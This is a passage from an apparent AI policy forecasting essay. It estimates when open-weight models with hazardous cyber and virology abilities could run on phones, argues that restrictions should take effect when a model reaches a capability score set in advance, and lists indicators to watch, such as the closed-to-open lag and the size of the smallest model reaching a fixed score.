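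The chance of a very late date hardly affects this decision. Lowering the slow end of Ho's interval from 2 to 1.5 would move the slow end of the phone example from 15 years to 25, but somebody planning for the 10% date would not change their plans. It is more useful to debate how soon the fastest plausible progress could produce an ability than whether it might take until 2040.

The calculation treats the cost of acting early as money, which is fair for patching software or stockpiling protective equipment but less fair for passing a law. A ban on open weights would also take useful models away from researchers and small companies, and legislators may not repeal it if the danger fails to appear. It makes more sense for measures like that to take effect only when a model reaches a score, set in advance, on a named test. Publication of the weights can't be the trigger, because the restriction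 would then come too late.

### What to watch

The most useful indicator is the size of the smallest open-weight model that reaches a fixed score on a private test of hazardous ability. Nobody publishes this figure, but a government institute could produce it by running each new model of about 8, 30 and 100 billion parameters through the same simulated attacks and virology questions every few months. The results would replace borrowed rates with measured ones. If the smallest model to match GLM-5.3 on long attacks still had half its parameters in August 2027, g would be about 2, and a phone would not run a model with that ability until the early 2030s. If a 30-billion-parameter model had matched it by then, g would be above 10.

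Even a few more years of such data would help. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, going from three years of data to five cuts the variance of a five-year forecast by a quarter.

The lag between closed and open-weight models is easier to track, since the UK's AI Security Institute and Epoch AI already measure it. In July 2026 the institute found a lag of 4 to 7 months for cybersecurity, which is how much warning defenders get before open-weight models catch up. Epoch's estimate for gaming cards dates from August 2025 and needs repeating, preferably with tests that take many steps.

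Memory prices and new laptops are worth checking only occasionally, because a surprise in either would move the date by only months. A change in China's policy on open weights would matter more for capabilities that only closed models have so far. Evidence that AI systems are finding better training methods by themselves would also matter more, because such methods could bring every date forward. That evidence would appear first inside a few companies, so outsiders would probably see it late. Barnett wants developers to be required to report it, among other things.
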